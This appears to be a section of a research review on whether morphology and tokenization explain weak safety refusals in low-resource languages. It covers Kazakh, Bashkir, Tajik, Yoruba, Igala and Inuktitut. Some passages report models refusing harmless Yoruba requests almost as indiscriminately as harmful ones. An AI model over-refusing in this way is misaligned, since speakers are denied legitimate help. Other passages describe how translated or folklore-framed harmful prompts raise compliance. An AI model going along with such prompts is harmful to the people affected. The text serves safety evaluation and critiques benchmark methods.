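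*TokEval* found no significant association between fertility and accuracy on a grammar test across 24 languages. Fragmentation may still hurt performance on some tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that it generally prevents a model from understanding a language it was trained on.

### From weak representations to missed refusals

The step to refusal has the least evidence. Shah and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and the correlation they found between fertility and sycophancy could have several other explanations. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) linked some refusal failures to tokenization and partly repaired them with further training. This makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't show that morphology is responsible.

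A tokenizer made for Kazakh would split Kazakh text into fewer tokens and might keep stems whole, but it wouldn't by itself teach the model to refuse. New tokens need training before they are useful, and *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) warns that adding tokens to an existing vocabulary often brings short-term gains that fail to generalize. English preference pairs contain almost no Kazakh tokens, so refusal would still have to transfer through whatever the model's English and Kazakh representations share.

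*Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) provides one rough comparison. It tested Sherkala-Chat, a Kazakh adaptation of Llama 3.1 8B whose tokenizer balances Kazakh and English. Sherkala-Chat gave safe answers to 87.1% of Kazakh prompts, versus 85.9% for Meta's instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. Sherkala-Chat also had extra Kazakh text and its own safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer. But if fragmentation were a major cause of unsafe answers, one would expect a larger improvement.

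### Belarusian, Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, an October 2026 study by Anastasiia Ivanova, allows a direct comparison of languages with different word structures. Ivanova gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same harmful requests in five languages. The resource classes in the table use a common scale from 0 (fewest resources) to 5 (most).

| Language | Word structure | Script | Native speakers | Resource class | Complied |
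|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | few endings | Latin | 380 million | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | fusional, rich | Cyrillic | 5.1 million | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | mostly isolating | Latin with tone marks | 47 million | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | agglutinative, rich | Cyrillic with extra letters | 1.1 million | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | moderate, mostly in verbs | Cyrillic with extra letters | 8.4 million | 1 | 92.0% |

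Morphology alone can't explain this order. Belarusian nouns change form for case and number, adjectives also for gender, and verbs for person and tense. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) suggests that such inflection in related Slavic languages may fragment words and interfere with a model's learning from examples. Yet the model complied with two and a half times as many harmful requests in Yoruba, whose words hardly change form, as in Belarusian. It also complied slightly more often in Tajik than in Bashkir, though Tajik nouns have far fewer endings.

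The order matches resource class, but five languages and one model are too few to establish the cause. Belarusian also resembles Russian, which has plenty of text in nearly the same alphabet. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian, but Persian uses Arabic script, so the two share few tokens. This could explain why a high-resource relative helped Belarusian more than Tajik. Shani and colleagues cite evidence that transliterating a language into a script the model handles better can improve performance. Testing the Tajik requests in Persian script would show whether this applies to refusal.

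The compliance figures probably overstate the danger because they count every answer that isn't a refusal, including useless ones. In Belarusian, for example, the attack success rate was about 16%, while the compliance rate was 24.7%. Google's translation system produced the new prompts, and Ivanova checked them by relying on Russian, Turkish and Persian, without native knowledge of the three target languages. Confidence in the Bashkir translations was lowest.

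The Yoruba figure may be too favourable for a different reason. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused harmless Yoruba requests almost as often as harmful ones, so some of the 14B model's refusals may also have been indiscriminate. Correcting for that would make Yoruba look worse and weaken the argument from morphology.

Inside the model, harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart in English, then Belarusian, Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. The Belarusian refusal direction was also close to the English one, and only the Bashkir and Tajik directions failed on every target. Strengthening the English direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. Languages with weaker representation also had weaker refusal, as the argument from morphology requires, but the weakness followed the amount of text in each language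 more closely than the number of endings.

These results come from a finished model, so they don't isolate the effect of English-only tuning. The experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues does isolate that effect, and it found that leakage in the 70B model varied widely among Slavic languages with similarly rich endings. Turkish would be a useful addition to Ivanova's test because its suffixes work much like those of Bashkir, but it has far more text.

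### What a 28% refusal rate in Kazakh means

Kazakh is agglutinative, like Bashkir, and a low refusal rate in Kazakh could easily be mistaken for support for the argument. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim et al., 2026) collected 5,717 prompts that native speakers wrote in Kazakh, in the style of children and teenagers. When the researchers sent 1,001 of these, 91 from each of 11 categories, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it refused 28.2%.

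The other 71.8% aren't all failures, because many of the prompts are requests for help or information, such as who to talk to about wanting to hurt oneself, what "extremism" means, or how to stop shaking before an exam. A good model should answer all three. The refusal rate was lowest for family problems (5.5%) and highest for illegal activities and regulated goods (53.8%), roughly as one would want. The 8.8% rate for racist content is more worrying, but that category also includes a question about whether a particular remark is racist.

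The test also counts safety warnings and referrals to support services as refusals, so a helpful answer that recommends seeing a doctor could count as one. This may be why the refusal rate for health questions was 50.5%.

Zaghouani and colleagues conclude that the prompts reveal gaps that English-only evaluation would miss. They have English translations of every prompt but report no results for them, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o would have refused more often in English.

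Goloburda and colleagues measured safety rather than refusal, and found that GPT-4o answered 95.8% of their 3,786 Kazakh prompts safely. This is compatible with the very different refusal figure because most of the safe answers gave general, harmless information instead of refusing, and many of the prompts only sounded harmful.

The same study compared Kazakh with Russian, which is fusional, on 500 pairs of harmful questions matched in meaning. It also tested versions that mixed the two languages, as many people in Kazakhstan do. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

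| Model | Kazakh | Russian | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1.6% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.0% | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| YandexGPT | 13.0% | 8.4% | 7.2% |

Two models were safer in Kazakh and two in Russian, so agglutination had no consistent effect. Goloburda and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes missed the risk in a Kazakh question and gave a generic answer that happened to be harmless.

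### Refusals that a keyword search misses

Zaghouani and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases in Kazakh, Russian and English. They warn that the search may miss indirect, polite or idiomatic Kazakh refusals. Kazakh word structure makes such a search harder than in English, where a few strings such as "I can't" and "unable to" cover many refusals.

Kazakh puts the negation inside the verb. The prompt about self-harm contains *aita alamyn*, "can I tell" (here in Latin letters), in which *al-* means "be able" and *-myn* means "I". Adding the negative suffix *-ma-* gives *aita almaimyn*, "I can't tell". "We can't tell" is *aita almaimyz*, and "I couldn't tell" is *aita almadym*. A search for *almaimyn* finds only the first of these three negative forms. A search for *alma*, which they share, finds all three but also flags any answer that mentions apples (*alma*) or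 the city of Almaty.

Politeness adds more forms. "Sorry" is *keshir* to a friend and *keshiriñiz* to someone addressed formally. Polite, indirect refusals are hard to detect in every language, but suffixes also multiply the forms a detector needs to recognise.

These misses can create a false safety gap. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the prompts in both English and Kazakh, and the detector finds all the English refusals but only 70% of the Kazakh ones. The measured rates would be 40% and 28%, so the model would seem to refuse less often in Kazakh, the language with richer morphology.

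### A benchmark of West African languages

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tests refusal in West African languages using only harmful prompts, so a missing refusal is more likely to be a real failure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the English prompts, 55% of the Yoruba, 50% of the Igbo, 40% of the Hausa and 35% of the Igala.

The order of refusal rates doesn't follow morphology either. Yoruba and Igala are closely related and both have little inflection, yet they had the highest and lowest rates of the four languages. Hausa, which marks gender and forms plurals in many ways, was in between. Faruna attributes the order to the amount of training data. But with only 14 prompts per language, the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three answers and could be chance.

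The gap with English is larger, but the prompts differed in framing as well as language. The English prompts were direct requests, whereas the African ones placed the request in a culturally familiar setting, such as folklore, a historical story or a role play. Such framing can make a model more compliant in any language. Translating the framed prompts into English would show how much of the drop came from language alone.

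Faruna's detector also looked only for English refusal phrases, so it would miss a refusal written in Yoruba. It counted answers of under 20 words as likely refusals, so it could mistake other short answers for refusals. An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, as the study by Anyanwu and colleagues showed with the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a low attack success rate in Yoruba.

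The benchmark's summary score needs correction too. Faruna defines it as the proportion of English refusals lost in the other language:

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{other}}}{R_{\text{English}}}$$

Here $R$ is the refusal rate. For Igala, this gives 1 − 35/90 = 0.61. The published value of 0.55 is the difference 0.90 − 0.35, and the scores for the other three languages are too low for the same reason.

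### Polysynthetic languages

Polysynthetic languages would be the most demanding test of the argument, because one word can express what takes a sentence in English. No alignment test in Inuktitut or Greenlandic appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether refusals learned from English preference pairs carry over to either language.

Inuktitut, which about 40,000 people speak in Canada, has an extreme variety of word forms. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) counted 1.56 million distinct forms among 10.9 million words of proceedings from the legislature of Nunavut, a territory in northern Canada, so each form appeared about seven times on average. A model that learned each form separately would have very little evidence about most of them, so a model of Inuktitut would need to rely heavily on recognising the parts of words.

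The proceedings contain more than a million matching sentence pairs in Inuktitut and English. They could help researchers build and check a translation system, although parliamentary debate is unlike a request to a chatbot. Native speakers would still need to write or review the prompts and confirm that the model understands ordinary questions.

Testing Greenlandic as well as Inuktitut would help separate the effects of word structure from those of script. The two languages are related and both polysynthetic, but Greenlandic uses the Latin alphabet, while many Inuktitut speakers write in syllabics, whose characters take three bytes each. If a model understood both languages equally well but refused reliably only in Greenlandic, word structure would be an unlikely cause of the weaker refusals in Inuktitut.
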